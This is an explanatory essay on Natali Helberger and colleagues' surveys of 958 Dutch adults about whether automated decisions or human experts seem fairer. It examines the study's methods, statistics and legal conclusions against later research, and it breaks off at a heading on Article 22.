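# Natali Helberger's surveys of public attitudes to automated decision-making

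## What did Helberger and her colleagues ask, and whom?

In automated decision-making (ADM), a computer program uses data to make a decision that a person previously made. For example, the Dutch police planned to start using cameras in October 2019 to detect drivers holding a phone. According to Ó Fathaigh and Appelman (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, the camera photographs the driver and registers the number plate, and a police officer checks the picture. If the officer agrees, a fine of 240 euros goes out automatically to the driver's home address. This form of ADM still involves a person, but the program would decide alone if no officer checked the picture.

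Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, and the communication scientists Theo Araujo, Sanne Kruikemeier and Claes de Vreese wanted to know how people subject to automated decisions judge them. They surveyed 958 Dutch adults and published two articles based on the answers in 2020. *In AI we trust?*, by all four researchers with Araujo as first author, compares how people rated decisions by artificial intelligence (AI) and by human experts in short invented stories. *Who is the fairest of them all?*, by Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese, analyses what people wrote in their own words about whether a human or a computer decides more fairly.

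### Why a lawyer needed a survey

Helberger works at the university's Institute for Information Law. She had already studied, with communication researchers, how audiences feel about editors and algorithms choosing their news. Kruikemeier had published on advertising based on people's online behaviour and on how people protect their privacy. The collaboration between law and communication research continued when Helberger and de Vreese went on to lead a research project on "the algorithmic society", for which the Dutch cabinet awarded 21.3 million euros, according to myScience's *Millions in funding allocated to research into 'the algorithmic society'*.

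The researchers worked together because of a gap in the debate about when ADM is fair. Most of the contributions had come from academics, civil society groups, technology developers and members of expert committees. Helberger and her colleagues don't find this unreasonable, given how complicated the subject is. But citizens have to live with the decisions and accept their authority, and very little research had asked for their views. A lawyer can work out what the rules demand of a decision-maker, but finding out whether people accept the result takes someone who knows how to run a survey.

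Helberger and her colleagues hoped to learn under which conditions people would accept automated decision-making, and what people expect of it. They did not want to settle the matter by majority vote, since they deny that citizens "should or could be the ultimate arbiters" and think that misconceptions about technology often cloud people's judgement.

### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

Helberger and her co-authors rely on a distinction familiar in law between substantive and procedural fairness. Substantive fairness concerns the outcome of a decision, including whether it discriminates and whether it respects privacy and other fundamental rights. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision is made, including whether the person concerned can see how it came about, whether anybody listens to their side, and whether they can challenge the result.

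Suppose two drivers go through the same red light, one out of impatience and the other because of a medical emergency, and an automatic system fines both. (One respondent gave nearly this example.) Computer scientists often define fairness as similar treatment for similar people, meaning that two people in the same situation should have about the same probability of each possible outcome. Somebody has to decide which facts determine whether the drivers are in the same situation. If the system records only the colour of the light and the number plate, they are. Under procedural fairness, the second driver should also get a chance to explain the emergency to someone who can cancel the fine.

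Helberger and her colleagues point out that research on algorithms had concentrated on outcomes and paid less attention to procedure. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a practice is fair if it follows principles that its participants could propose to one another and accept. On this view, acceptance is part of fairness, which gives a lawyer a reason to care about it. But Rawls meant what people could agree to under suitable conditions, which is not the same as what they say in a survey.

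In the article, Helberger and her co-authors also draw on the legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar's list of six judicial virtues, picking out the ones that bear on machines. Judicial perception, the ability to see which facts of an individual case matter, seems to be a human strength. Temperance, impartiality and independence are harder for humans, who have passions, interests and bad days, and people often credit computers with these qualities. But van Domselaar argues that emotions can help a judge to perceive a case properly, so a machine without feelings may lack something it needs.

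### Two expectations from earlier research

Earlier studies gave the team reasons to expect either answer. In 2018, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what they called algorithm appreciation, a preference for advice or decisions from an algorithm over those from a person. One explanation is the machine heuristic, communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar's term for the mental shortcut of assuming, without examining a system, that it is objective and unbiased because it is a machine. People take this shortcut more easily because they tend to treat a computer as a source in its own right and forget the programmer behind it. Sundar and Jinyoung Kim found that the heuristic makes some people more willing to give personal information to a machine than to a human.

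Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described it in 2015. It may arise because people don't believe an algorithm can learn from its errors. The three researchers later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

These expectations can be compatible, since a person can trust computers in general and still stop using one that has just made a mistake. The type of task seems to matter too. *Application of artificial intelligence* (Klein, Depping and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee on management decisions. People found an algorithm's decision less fair and less trustworthy than a manager's for tasks that seem to need human skills, such as hiring, but saw no difference for mechanical tasks, such as planning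 work schedules.

Research on trust in automation had mostly treated people as operators of a system, like a pilot with an autopilot, and much less as the subjects of its decisions. Few studies had directly compared attitudes to machine and human decision-makers in a broad sample of the population.

### The questions

Before answering the fairness question, respondents read that ADM by artificial intelligence or computers means "computer programs that can make decisions that were previously made by humans", and that computers make these decisions automatically, on the basis of data. This definition is broad enough to cover both a speed camera and a program that sends people to prison. It doesn't specify whether the program follows fixed rules or learns from examples, how often it goes wrong, or whether anyone checks the result. Such wording can matter a good deal, because it affects what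 respondents have in mind when they rate a system. When Klein and colleagues later wrote their own scenarios, by contrast, they told participants that the system had passed a test and was intelligent, reliable and transparent.

One of the questionnaire's two main instruments was a set of scenarios from media, health and justice, three sectors in which the team expected ADM to affect people's rights and well-being. ADM was already in use in all three sectors in the Netherlands. In the examples that Ó Fathaigh and Appelman collected, news organisations used software to help choose which articles each reader sees, doctors used a program that flags unusual growth in children as a possible sign of disease or abuse, and a private arbitration service called e-Court had a computer produce verdicts for a human arbiter to review and sign.

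In each sector, the researchers varied whether a human expert or AI made the decision and whether its impact on the person concerned was high or low. Respondents read randomly assigned versions and rated the decisions on scales. If people rate the AI version of a story as fairer than an otherwise identical human version, the change of decision-maker explains the gap, apart from chance. This only works if people notice who is deciding, and quite a few apparently didn't. The 958 respondents gave three scenario answers each, 2,874 in total, and the team dropped 818 of them, about 28%, after checking whether respondents had taken in the version they read. Including those answers left the results largely the same.

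Scales can't show why people answer as they do, and people rating a hypothetical case have nothing at stake. Someone who calls an automated fine fair in a questionnaire might feel differently after receiving one.

Helberger and her colleagues also asked a single open question about who would "make a fairer decision: a human or artificial intelligence/computer". Respondents could answer in their own words, with a brief reason and an example of the decision they had in mind. The answers averaged 19 words, with a standard deviation just as large, so many must have been very short and a few long. Coders could assign a clear position to 669 of the 958 answers.

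An open question can show what comes to people's minds, including reasons that researchers would not have thought to list. It is much less useful for measuring how many people hold each view. One respondent may have pictured a parking fine and another a murder trial, but their answers were counted as replies to the same question. The question also didn't define "fairer", so some people will have judged outcomes and others procedures. It asked respondents to compare a human with a machine, although many real systems, like the phone cameras, combine the two. Helberger and her colleagues chose these extremes deliberately, to get clear and intuitive answers, and they list the lack of mixed systems among the limitations.

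### The people who answered

The respondents came from a Dutch opinion research company's database of more than 115,000 registered members. The team invited a random sample of 3,072 members aged 18 or over, which matched the national population on age, gender, region and level of education. Of these, 1,069 accepted, and 958 completed the survey and gave informed consent. Their average age was 50.9 years, and 49% were women.

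The article calls this a representative sample, which is true in a limited sense. The matching applied to the people the team invited, and 69% of them did not end up in the data. Everyone in the database had also signed up to answer surveys, which most people never do. Matching on age and education can't guarantee a match on things that nobody measured, and the obvious worry here is comfort with technology. If people who join opinion panels are more at ease with computers than their neighbours of the same age and schooling, the survey will make the Dutch look friendlier to ADM than they are.

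For a truly random sample of 958, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. That margin covers only chance variation in who is sampled, so the real uncertainty about what share of the Dutch public holds a given view is larger by an unknown amount.

The scenario comparisons are more reliable. Both versions of a story went to randomly chosen groups from the same panel, so a general fondness for computers can't make the groups differ before they start reading. It should raise ratings of the AI version in both high-impact and low-impact stories, and it could still change the size of the gap between AI and human experts. Evidence from other research is fairly reassuring on this point. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, a survey experiment with 1,008 Americans in October 2022, used a commercial sample that matched the population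 on a few traits, and cites research in which such samples gave largely the same experimental effects as random ones.

A national sample of this size, however, contains few people who have lost a benefit or been turned down for a job because of an algorithm, and their opinions might be the most informed. Helberger and her co-authors want later studies to look at people's previous experience with automated decision-making, as well as their occupation and economic position.

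The survey must predate 25 September 2018, when a first report on the data was published. That was four years before ChatGPT, and before the big Dutch public argument about government algorithms that came with the case against SyRI, a system that profiled people in the welfare state to detect risks. A court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that SyRI breached the European Convention on Human Rights. One round of questions can't show whether such events changed anyone's mind. The opinion monitor of AlgoSoc, the research consortium around the later "algorithmic society" project, is better suited to that, with around 4,000 people interviewed in each of five rounds between March 2024 and May 2026, again about health, justice and media.

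### One sample behind three publications

*Automated Decision-Making Fairness in an AI-driven World* (Araujo, de Vreese and colleagues, 2018) is a report that gives an overview of what the public knew, hoped and feared about AI. Its ten authors include all four who wrote *In AI we trust?*, and it came out of a collaboration between five Dutch universities. It uses survey responses from the same 958 people as the two articles of 2020.

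The three publications report on the same survey, though their different titles and partly different authors could lead readers to count three surveys with similar results. If the panel happened to favour technology, that would affect the results in all three. A result that appears in both the scenario ratings and the open answers is less likely to come from the wording of a single question, but this agreement can't reveal a problem with the sample. Detecting one requires surveying other people, such as the 221 participants in Germany to whom Klein and colleagues gave their new scenarios about hiring and office work.

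## Did people rate AI decisions as better or worse than those of human experts?

In the scenario experiment, people often rated a decision by AI as highly as the same decision by a human expert, and sometimes more highly. This is a little surprising given the other main finding of *In AI we trust?*, that the same 958 people were generally concerned about the risks of ADM in society as a whole and had mixed opinions about whether it is fair or useful.

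### Who worries about ADM in general

Older respondents saw more risk in automated decision-making in general, and more educated respondents viewed it more positively. Those who worried about their online privacy were more negative about it, while those who felt able to protect their privacy were more positive. These correlations don't establish causes, since someone who already distrusts computers may worry about privacy for that reason.

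Theo Araujo and Claes de Vreese tested these patterns as hypotheses in a much larger survey. In *Humans vs. AI*, Araujo, Brosius and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 6,643 people in ten European countries, who took the survey's final round between 1 and 12 July 2019. The Dutch were the largest group, at 1,067. Privacy concerns, confidence in protecting one's privacy and sociodemographic characteristics mattered again. The main factors the survey added were trust and politics.

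Institutional trust means confidence in bodies such as parliament, and the researchers thought it could affect attitudes to AI in either direction. People who trust parliament might see no reason to automate its decisions, or they might trust it to oversee automated systems. The results fit the second idea better. People with more institutional trust were more positive about AI that recommends news and AI that moderates users and posts on social media. However, people who trusted the media more were more negative about AI creating or recommending news.

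People further from the political centre were more negative about AI, both in the media and in society more broadly. The researchers had expected them to welcome AI in the media as a way around editors they distrust. People on the right, however, were more positive about AI for news.

This matters for the Dutch experiment because how people compare AI with a human expert depends partly on what they think of the expert. Someone with a low opinion of judges or journalists can rate a computer as equal to them without thinking highly of it.

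### Six stories, two decision-makers

The team wrote a high-impact and a low-impact story for each of the three sectors. Each story had two versions, one in which AI made the decision and one in which a human expert did. Respondents rated the twelve versions for fairness, usefulness and risk. If the 2,874 answers were spread evenly, each version received about 240, or about 170 excluding people who had apparently not taken in what they read.

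Klein and colleagues, who later built on the experiment, summarise its results for risk. With high-impact and low-impact stories combined, they report no significant difference between AI and human experts in any of the three sectors. In the high-impact stories, people saw the AI's decisions as less risky. In the low-impact stories there was no difference. This agrees with the article's own summary, in which AI often did as well as the experts or better. (Their account has a slip in it: at one point the three sectors are media, health and medicine, although justice turns up correctly later.)

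A difference found in half of the stories can stop being statistically significant when all of them are combined, but only under certain conditions. Suppose AI lowers perceived risk in the high-impact stories and has no effect in the low-impact ones. Combining them halves the average effect. It also doubles the number of answers, but that reduces the random error only by a factor of about 1.4 (√2). The effect measured in standard errors therefore falls to about 71% of what it was. An effect of 2.5 standard errors would drop to about 1.8, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

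If AI made no difference in the low-impact stories, its advantage in the high-impact ones was probably modest, because an effect above roughly 2.8 standard errors would have remained statistically significant when the two were combined. The advantage could have been larger only if people slightly favoured the human expert in the low-impact stories, which would have cancelled out part of it.

The pattern also does not prove that high stakes make people prefer AI. An effect of 2.1 standard errors is statistically significant and one of 1.5 is not, yet the two are nearly the same size. Supporting the claim about stakes would require a direct test of whether the gap between AI and human experts differs between the two kinds of story.

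A finding of "no difference" also calls for caution, because the experiment could have missed a mild preference for human experts in a particular story, though it would probably have detected a strong one. With about 170 answers per version, the gap between AI and a human expert in a single story has to reach about a fifth of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. That is about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

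Removing the answers of inattentive readers can undo the random assignment. If people who are sceptical of AI were more likely to notice that a computer was deciding, the AI group would keep its sceptics and lose many of the rest, and AI would look worse than it should. It would look better than it should if enthusiasts were more likely to notice.

Keeping every answer avoids this bias but makes any real gap look smaller, by about 28% if 28% of readers never registered who was deciding. The two methods have different weaknesses but gave largely the same results, with some exceptions that the researchers list, so removing answers is unlikely to have produced the main pattern.

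### Why people can worry about ADM and still rate it well

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A question about ADM in society includes no comparison with humans, so respondents can call ADM risky without believing that people are any safer. The experiment does compare AI with human experts. If respondents rated both five out of seven for risk, the experiment would show no difference between them, even though respondents considered both risky.

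Scale may matter as well, because a faulty program used across a country can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, while a doctor who misjudges a case harms one patient. A story about a single decision leaves this out. Someone could accept the decision in the story and, without contradiction, still worry about having all such decisions made that way.

People may instead have judged AI and human experts by different standards. A respondent who expects little of computers might rate a program highly for a decision they would rate as average if a judge made it. Different people rated the AI and human versions of each story, so nobody had to compare them and notice a double standard. The survey's open question about fairness asked for a direct comparison, so it is a useful check on the ratings.

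Another explanation is that people mostly fear algorithms in the abstract. Gabi Schaap, who had also worked on the 2018 report, studied this with Tibor Bosse and Paul Hendriks Vettehen at Radboud University. They concluded that acceptance of ADM depends on its benefits and on how much control people keep, not on whether a human or an algorithm decides. In AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), the researchers contrast the public debate, in which algorithms seem scary, with concrete situations, in which "the objections suddenly fall away". They caution that people who look mainly at what they stand to gain may give up more autonomy than they would like.

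Asking about a specific use of ADM doesn't always make people more favorable to it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that 56% of people found automated risk assessment for parole unacceptable and 57% objected to automated screening of job applicants' résumés. Parole is a high-impact decision in the justice system, where the Dutch respondents saw less risk in AI than in a human expert. But people can call a parole algorithm unacceptable without saying whether a parole board would do better, so the lack of a comparison with human experts is a more convincing explanation than abstractness alone.

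### Later experiments

*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025), the closest later test among these studies, found that people trusted decisions with human involvement more than those supported by AI-based ADM in medical diagnosis, hiring and transport. They did not do so in financial investment. The experiment was part of an online survey of 2,100 people in Hungary, who read about hypothetical decisions and were randomly assigned to be told either that humans were involved or that AI-based ADM supported the decisions. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

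This doesn't necessarily overturn the Dutch result. The two experiments took place in different countries and years, and health is the only area they share. The Hungarian participants also rated trust, while the Dutch respondents rated fairness, usefulness and risk. Someone might consider a program useful, and no riskier than a doctor, and still not trust it. Studies of trust also vary. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2021 review by Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions found that researchers had studied it inconsistently. Still, the Hungarian sample was more than twice as large, and participants preferred humans in three of the four areas, so the result counts against the claim that people generally rate AI as highly as human experts.

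The two studies agree on who is more comfortable with AI. In Hungary, AI reduced trust less among people who had low privacy concerns, a good understanding of AI or an open personality. So the average gap between AI and human experts probably depends on who is in the sample.

Lee's distinction between mechanical tasks and those needing human skills only partly reconciles the experiments. It fits hiring, where the Hungarians preferred human involvement, and perhaps investment, which is largely calculation. It fits transport less well, because driving a vehicle or routing traffic doesn't obviously require the skills needed to judge a job applicant. Fear of physical harm may matter more in transport.

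*Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, a review of studies on public perception, finds that people accept AI more readily in dermatology or radiology than in surgery, where the consequences of a mistake feel more severe. This is nearly the opposite of the Dutch finding that people rated AI better when the stakes were high. Some people in the reviewed studies would also rather share sensitive data with AI than with a human doctor, because they think AI is less likely to misuse it. Among the Dutch respondents, by contrast, privacy concerns were associated with more negative attitudes.

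People can have similar levels of worry about medical decisions by doctors and by AI but still trust doctors more. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* collected written comments from 1,185 participants on decisions by a doctor alone, with a risk calculator and with AI. Concerns about accuracy and mistakes appeared in 8.5% of the comments on AI and 5.8% of those on the doctor. Doubts about the decision-maker's knowledge or ability were slightly more common for the doctor, at 9.8% against 8.2%. But 95 people expressed confidence in the doctor, compared with 20 for AI. A questionnaire about risk alone could miss this difference.

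The evidence on media is mixed. Some studies cited in Araujo and colleagues' ten-country article found little difference in how readers judged texts by machines and by journalists, while others found that readers rated a text higher for credibility or expertise when they believed a journalist wrote it. Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues found in 2021 that people considered humans more just than AI at creating and moderating content.

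### The workplace scenarios

The experiment by Klein and colleagues borrows the Dutch one's division into high-impact and low-impact decisions, but it is not a repeat. Participants read about an invented company, Schneider and Co. KG, which is restructuring and has advertised several jobs on a recruiting portal. New software compares the applicants' profiles with the requirements of each job. In the high-impact version, it draws up an employment contract and emails it to the suitable applicant, so that the company loses no time. In the low-impact version, it invites the three most suitable applicants to interviews, after which the company decides. Both groups read that applicants receive a detailed explanation of why the software selected them and can look up the criteria.

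AI makes the selection in both versions, so the experiment can test whether a bigger decision by AI seems riskier than a smaller one, but not whether either would seem riskier if a human recruiter made it. Participants also had to imagine that the software had just hired them or invited them to an interview. Being hired is the bigger event but also the more welcome one, so the experiment can't separate the two effects, and people may worry less about a powerful program that has decided in their favour. A story about a rejected applicant would have been a better test of risk.

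Klein and colleagues also wanted to know whether older people see more risk, as older respondents did in the Dutch survey. Their sample isn't well suited to this question. The average age was 32, compared with 50.9 in the Dutch survey, and only about 14 of the 221 participants (6.3%) were 56 or older.

Their second experiment is closer to how companies might use such software. In one story, a program evaluates employees' performance in the last quarter from data on the amount, pace and quality of their work and whether they met their deadlines. In another, a program finds customer service staff with free time and assigns them to a sales campaign. Participants read either that the program acts alone or that a human expert checks it and can step in, a comparison the Dutch survey left out. But this experiment, too, has no version in which a manager decides without the software, so it can't show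 whether people prefer AI to human experts.

### Dutch attitudes since the survey

Helberger and de Vreese have remained involved in measuring public opinion. The AlgoSoc (2025) conference programme lists Helberger as the consortium's scientific director, and both signed the conference report on behalf of the AlgoSoc community.

However, the results of the consortium's opinion monitor are hard to compare with those of the 2018 survey. According to AlgoSoc, all five rounds of the monitor use Centerdata's LISS panel, a different source of respondents from the 2018 survey's. If the Dutch now seem more worried than they did in 2018, the change of panel could partly explain it, as could any change in question wording. Two rounds of the monitor are easier to compare with each other. Each has around 4,000 respondents, so if the samples were random, a shift of about two percentage points on the same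 question would be enough to stand out from chance.

The monitor records people's perceptions of AI and automated decision-making and their experiences with them, so it matches the first half of *In AI we trust?* better than the scenario ratings. To find out whether people in 2026 still rate AI as highly as a human expert, researchers would have to run the scenario experiment again, not just repeat a general question.

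The general picture also depends on how much people know about ADM. In April 2025, the Dutch research company Invior sent a questionnaire on algorithmic decisions to 10,000 members of its citizens' panel, and 1,480 completed it. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* reports the main finding that most people don't know their rights in such cases. The response rate was only 15%, and those who answered were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't, so the wider population may know even less.

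## Whom did people call fairer, and what reasons did they give?

When the survey asked people directly whether AI or humans were the fairer decision-makers, 362 chose AI and 223 chose humans. This makes it less likely that AI did well in the scenarios only because people expected little of it.

### Sorting the answers

Helberger and Araujo each read the same 100 answers and gave short labels, called codes, to what respondents had said. They combined about 180 codes into 31 themes, including "AI cannot detect lies" and "Ability to err". The most frequent themes went into a codebook, a set of instructions for sorting all the answers.

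Two coders from outside the study then sorted each answer into one of six categories for who is fairer, and separately marked the reasons it contained. An answer could therefore contain a reason without taking a side. One respondent, for example, had no idea who was fairer but still wanted human control.

To check whether the coders understood the categories in the same way, the team had both of them sort some of the same answers and calculated Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how often two coders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

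alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. In the second round of training, the coders agreed on whom the respondent called fairer in 88 of 100 answers, so they disagreed on 12%. If they had assigned categories at random, in the proportions of the final results, they would have disagreed on about 71%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.12/0.71, or 0.83. This is above the usual minimum of 0.667, so the counts of who chose AI and who chose humans are fairly reliable.

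### Did "most respondents" choose AI?

| Who is fairer? | Answers | Share of all 958 | Share of 669 valid responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 362 | 38% | 54% |
| Humans | 223 | 23% | 33% |
| Depends on the circumstances | 57 | 6% | 9% |
| No difference between them | 18 | 2% | 3% |
| The two in combination | 9 | 1% | 1% |
| No clear answer | 289 | 30% | – |

The abstract of Helberger and colleagues' article gives the sample size as 958 and reports that "most respondents" assume AI-driven systems are fairer than human decision-makers. That is true of the valid responses, 54% of which were for AI, but only 38% of all respondents chose AI. The body of the article uses the more careful wording "largest share".

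Leaving out the 289 other answers makes sense where the coders couldn't tell what someone meant. But the category also includes people who wrote that they didn't know, and these people aren't convinced that AI is fairer. Even the 54% is a narrow majority, given a margin of error of about four percentage points for a random sample of 669.

The missing responses are much less likely to hide a tie between AI and humans. About 214 of the 289 people without a valid response (74%) would have had to choose humans to eliminate AI's lead.

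*Automation scenarios* (2024), a study of attitudes in Estonia, Germany and Sweden, nevertheless repeats the stronger claim that "most participants" in the Dutch survey perceived ADM as fairer, and doesn't mention the excluded answers. It also says that respondents "commonly acknowledge" the role of programmers in ensuring fairness, but 6.5% of the answers mentioned that humans program AI, and some of those gave this as a reason not to trust it.

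### The same reason on both sides

Respondents cited emotion far more often than any other reason, but drew opposite conclusions from it. One wrote that "a person will generally make fairer decisions because a person has feelings", and feared that a robot judge would never consider mitigating circumstances. Another wrote, "The computer would be the fairest. No feelings play a role".

Of the 585 people who clearly chose a side, 21.9% chose AI and mentioned emotion, and 9.4% chose humans and mentioned it. Because more people chose AI overall, the last two columns below show what percentage of each group mentioned each of the six main reasons.

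| Reason mentioned | All 958 answers | People who chose AI | People who chose humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 25.4% | 35% | 25% |
| AI works from data and calculation | 10.5% | 14% | 9% |
| Humans program AI | 6.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Risk of manipulation | 4.3% | 6% | 1% |
| Need for a human touch | 4.3% | 2% | 7% |
| Weighing arguments and context | 3.6% | 2% | 9% |

The differences between the two groups are statistically significant for every reason except data and programming, which could support either side. Some respondents thought a computer would be objective because it works from facts, while another objected that social and emotional matters can hardly be put into data. Some expected AI to be fair if its makers programmed it correctly. Others pointed out that people write the rules, so a system can only be as fair as they are. These respondents considered the programmer's role,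 which the machine heuristic would lead us to expect them to overlook.

Respondents mostly cited the risk of manipulation as a reason to call AI fairer. One thought that you can influence a human but not a computer that is already running, though another asked who checks whether somebody has tampered with the data. Those who mentioned weighing arguments mostly favoured humans, because a person can notice the medical emergency behind a traffic offence. But one supporter of AI pointed out that people forget things, whereas a computer can take every detail into account.

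In another 4.2% of answers, fairness depended on the type of decision, often with computers fairer for technical matters and people for emotional ones. About 1% discussed what fairness is. One of these respondents thought that a computer can be fairer because it keeps to the rules and gives everyone equal opportunities, while a human can be fairer because they know when to make an exception. If respondents mean different things by fairness, two of them can agree about what computers do and still give opposite answers.

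Only 0.9%, about nine people, rejected automated decision-making on principle. One of them agreed that AI might be more objective but still insisted that a human make the final judgement.

Many more people might have agreed with a reason if someone had suggested it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 58% of Americans said that computer programs will always reflect some human bias. That is about nine times the share of Dutch respondents who brought up programmers unprompted. The countries and questions differ, but 0.9% probably also greatly underestimates how many Dutch people would object to ADM on principle.

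### Age and education

Helberger and colleagues used logistic regression to find out who was more likely to choose AI as fairer, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who chose AI for each person who chose humans, about 1.6 (362/223) in the whole group. An odds ratio is the number that multiplies the odds when one characteristic goes up by one unit and the others stay the same.

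The odds ratio for choosing AI is 0.98 per year of age, which compounds to about 0.45 over 40 years, so a 40-year age gap roughly halves the odds. If 30-year-olds chose AI by two to one (67%), 70-year-olds of the same gender and education would choose it by about 0.9 to one (47%). This estimate is rough, because the confidence interval of 0.97 to 0.99 per year means the odds could fall by anything from a third to 70% over the 40 years.

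Each additional level of education multiplies the odds by 1.34. Three levels multiply them by about 2.4, enough to cancel out the 40-year age gap. There was no significant difference between men and women. The model covers only the 585 people who picked a side, so it can't show whether older or less educated people were more likely to be undecided.

One possible explanation for AI's lead is an almost idealistic belief in the objectivity of ADM, which Helberger and her co-authors suspect some respondents hold and call "dangerous because misleading". If this belief came from simple ignorance, educated people should be more sceptical of ADM, but they were less so. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* notes that, in the same survey, people who knew about subjects such as programming and algorithms considered ADM fairer. They may know the flaws of these systems and still think humans are worse.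 They may also be overconfident, or less likely than others to suffer from a bad automated decision. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Education also affected the reasons people gave. With each higher level of education, the odds of writing that fairness depends on the type of decision were about 1.5 times as high, and women's odds of writing this were about 2.6 times men's. The researchers tested 27 such associations, pairing each of nine reasons with three characteristics. Six were significant at the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce one or two. I would put little weight on the weakest of the six, such as older people mentioning the human touch more often.

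### What the question could measure

Respondents were asked for an example of a decision, but the article doesn't break down the results by example. Some respondents seem to have been thinking mainly of humans who had disappointed them, and Donald Trump was mentioned. Someone who prefers a computer to a president might not prefer it to their doctor.

Other research suggests that the choice of example matters a great deal. According to MIT Sloan, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't need personalisation. The Dutch respondents had just read that computers decide based on data, which may have made them think of decisions that can be calculated. In *Humans versus machines*, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by writing scenarios that varied the context and the design of the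 system.

Helberger and her colleagues acknowledge that they worded the question broadly to capture a general trend, and they want later studies to compare areas such as justice, work, public services and education. The results are also limited because the question asked people to choose between two extremes. Only nine people answered that humans and AI should work together, but we can't judge from this how popular the combination would be, because the question did little to prompt that answer.

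The coding of the reasons is less reliable than the coding of who is fairer. Four of the nine categories fell below 0.667:

- AI works from data and calculation (0.623)
- fairness depends on the type of decision (0.658)
- what fairness is (0.663)
- principled refusal (0.663)

The team kept them because it treated anything from 0.60 as nearly acceptable. For rare reasons, even a high rate of agreement means little. The coders agreed about principled refusal in 99 of 100 answers, but an alpha of 0.663 then implies that they both found it in one answer and disagreed about one other. Emotion, at 0.81, is on much firmer ground. (The appendix gives weighing arguments 100% agreement and an alpha of 0.1, which must be a misprint for 1.0.)

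### Identical predictions, different ratings

An experiment from the University of Toronto seems to contradict the Dutch result. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 American crowdworkers ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the person would repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others read that a statistical model had made the same ones. For each applicant, participants guessed whether the prediction was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid, and rated the prediction.

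Four of the ten predictions were wrong, all of them bad assessments of people who repaid their loans. For some participants these errors affected two men and two women, and for others four women.

Participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's by 0.33 standard deviations, so the average rating for the model was lower than roughly 63% of the ratings for the analyst. The gap was not significant before participants saw the first error. Afterwards, the model's ratings fell further than the analyst's if the errors affected only women, but not significantly further if they affected both sexes. Participants eventually rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model.

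Both results can be true, because the Dutch respondents were free to assume that a computer would make better decisions than a person. Mok and colleagues prevented this assumption by giving the model and the analyst the same record. This fits algorithm aversion, since people who expect computers to decide more fairly may still blame a computer more than a person for the same mistake. High expectations could even increase the blame. Mok and colleagues suggest that people expect humans to be biased and hold machines to a higher standard.

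The errors don't explain everything, since the Toronto participants didn't rate the model above the analyst even before they saw an error. But a study of 179 people could easily miss a small advantage. The Dutch count also doesn't reflect how strongly people felt, so a respondent who found AI very slightly fairer counted as much as one who was certain.

People's answers may also depend on whether they imagine the decision being about them. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants, mostly about workplace decisions such as allocating resources or punishing someone for breaking a rule. Participants considered AI and humans about equally fair when the decision was in their favour, but considered AI fairer when it went against them, partly because it seemed unemotional. Lack of emotion was also the quality that Dutch supporters of AI mentioned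 most.

Choi and Chao think their results differ from some earlier ones because their participants could lose something they already had, while people in the earlier studies were applying for something new. A loan applicant also seeks something new, but the Toronto participants were only watching, so their ratings don't test this explanation.

Choi and Chao also found that AI's advantage shrank when they reminded people that AI can be biased. A model that wrongly turns down four women and no men is a much more vivid reminder. The Dutch respondents got no reminder before they answered, and some who chose AI might have changed their minds with one.

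## What did the authors conclude for the law, and do the findings support it?

Helberger and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should make automated decisions fair and also ask which decisions the law should forbid anyone to automate. More people in their survey chose AI as fairer than chose humans, but the authors argue that someone can consider a machine fairer and still not accept its decision.

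### Fairness and justice

The argument builds on Rawls's idea of rules that people could agree on. Citizens will never all agree that a given judgment is fair, so a society depends on their accepting judgments that follow the agreed rules. Helberger and her co-authors think acceptance takes more than an unbiased result, because people also want the decision-maker to respect their dignity, show some understanding of emotions and properly consider their case. A decision can therefore be fair without being just. One respondent expected a computer always to decide more fairly than a human, but found it "questionable" whether its decisions would always be ethically acceptable.

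Most of the debate about ADM has been about how to design a system that weighs the relevant factors fairly. The authors see much less discussion of whether a society wants that kind of fairness for a particular decision, which it might not, even if the system works perfectly. They have in mind decisions that depend on facts a model captures badly, such as a person's intent, an emergency or a relationship of dependence. They also mention moral choices that no rule settles, and cases in which human vulnerability and dignity are at stake. They suggest that lawmakers might rule out ADM "in any form" for some decisions, and cite a French ban on semi-automated and fully automated decisions that evaluate aspects of someone's personality.

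Helberger and her co-authors doubt how well citizens understand the technology, so they don't expect to draw these lines from a survey. But they apply this caution unevenly, calling an idealistic belief in the objectivity of machines misleading while treating the wish for a human touch as a guide for policy. This is somewhat justified, because whether computers are objective is largely a question of fact, on which people can be wrong, whereas wanting a human to hear your case is mainly a preference. Even so, that preference can rest on a mistake, for instance if people overestimate how carefully an official would read their file.

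### Article 22 and a refused benefit

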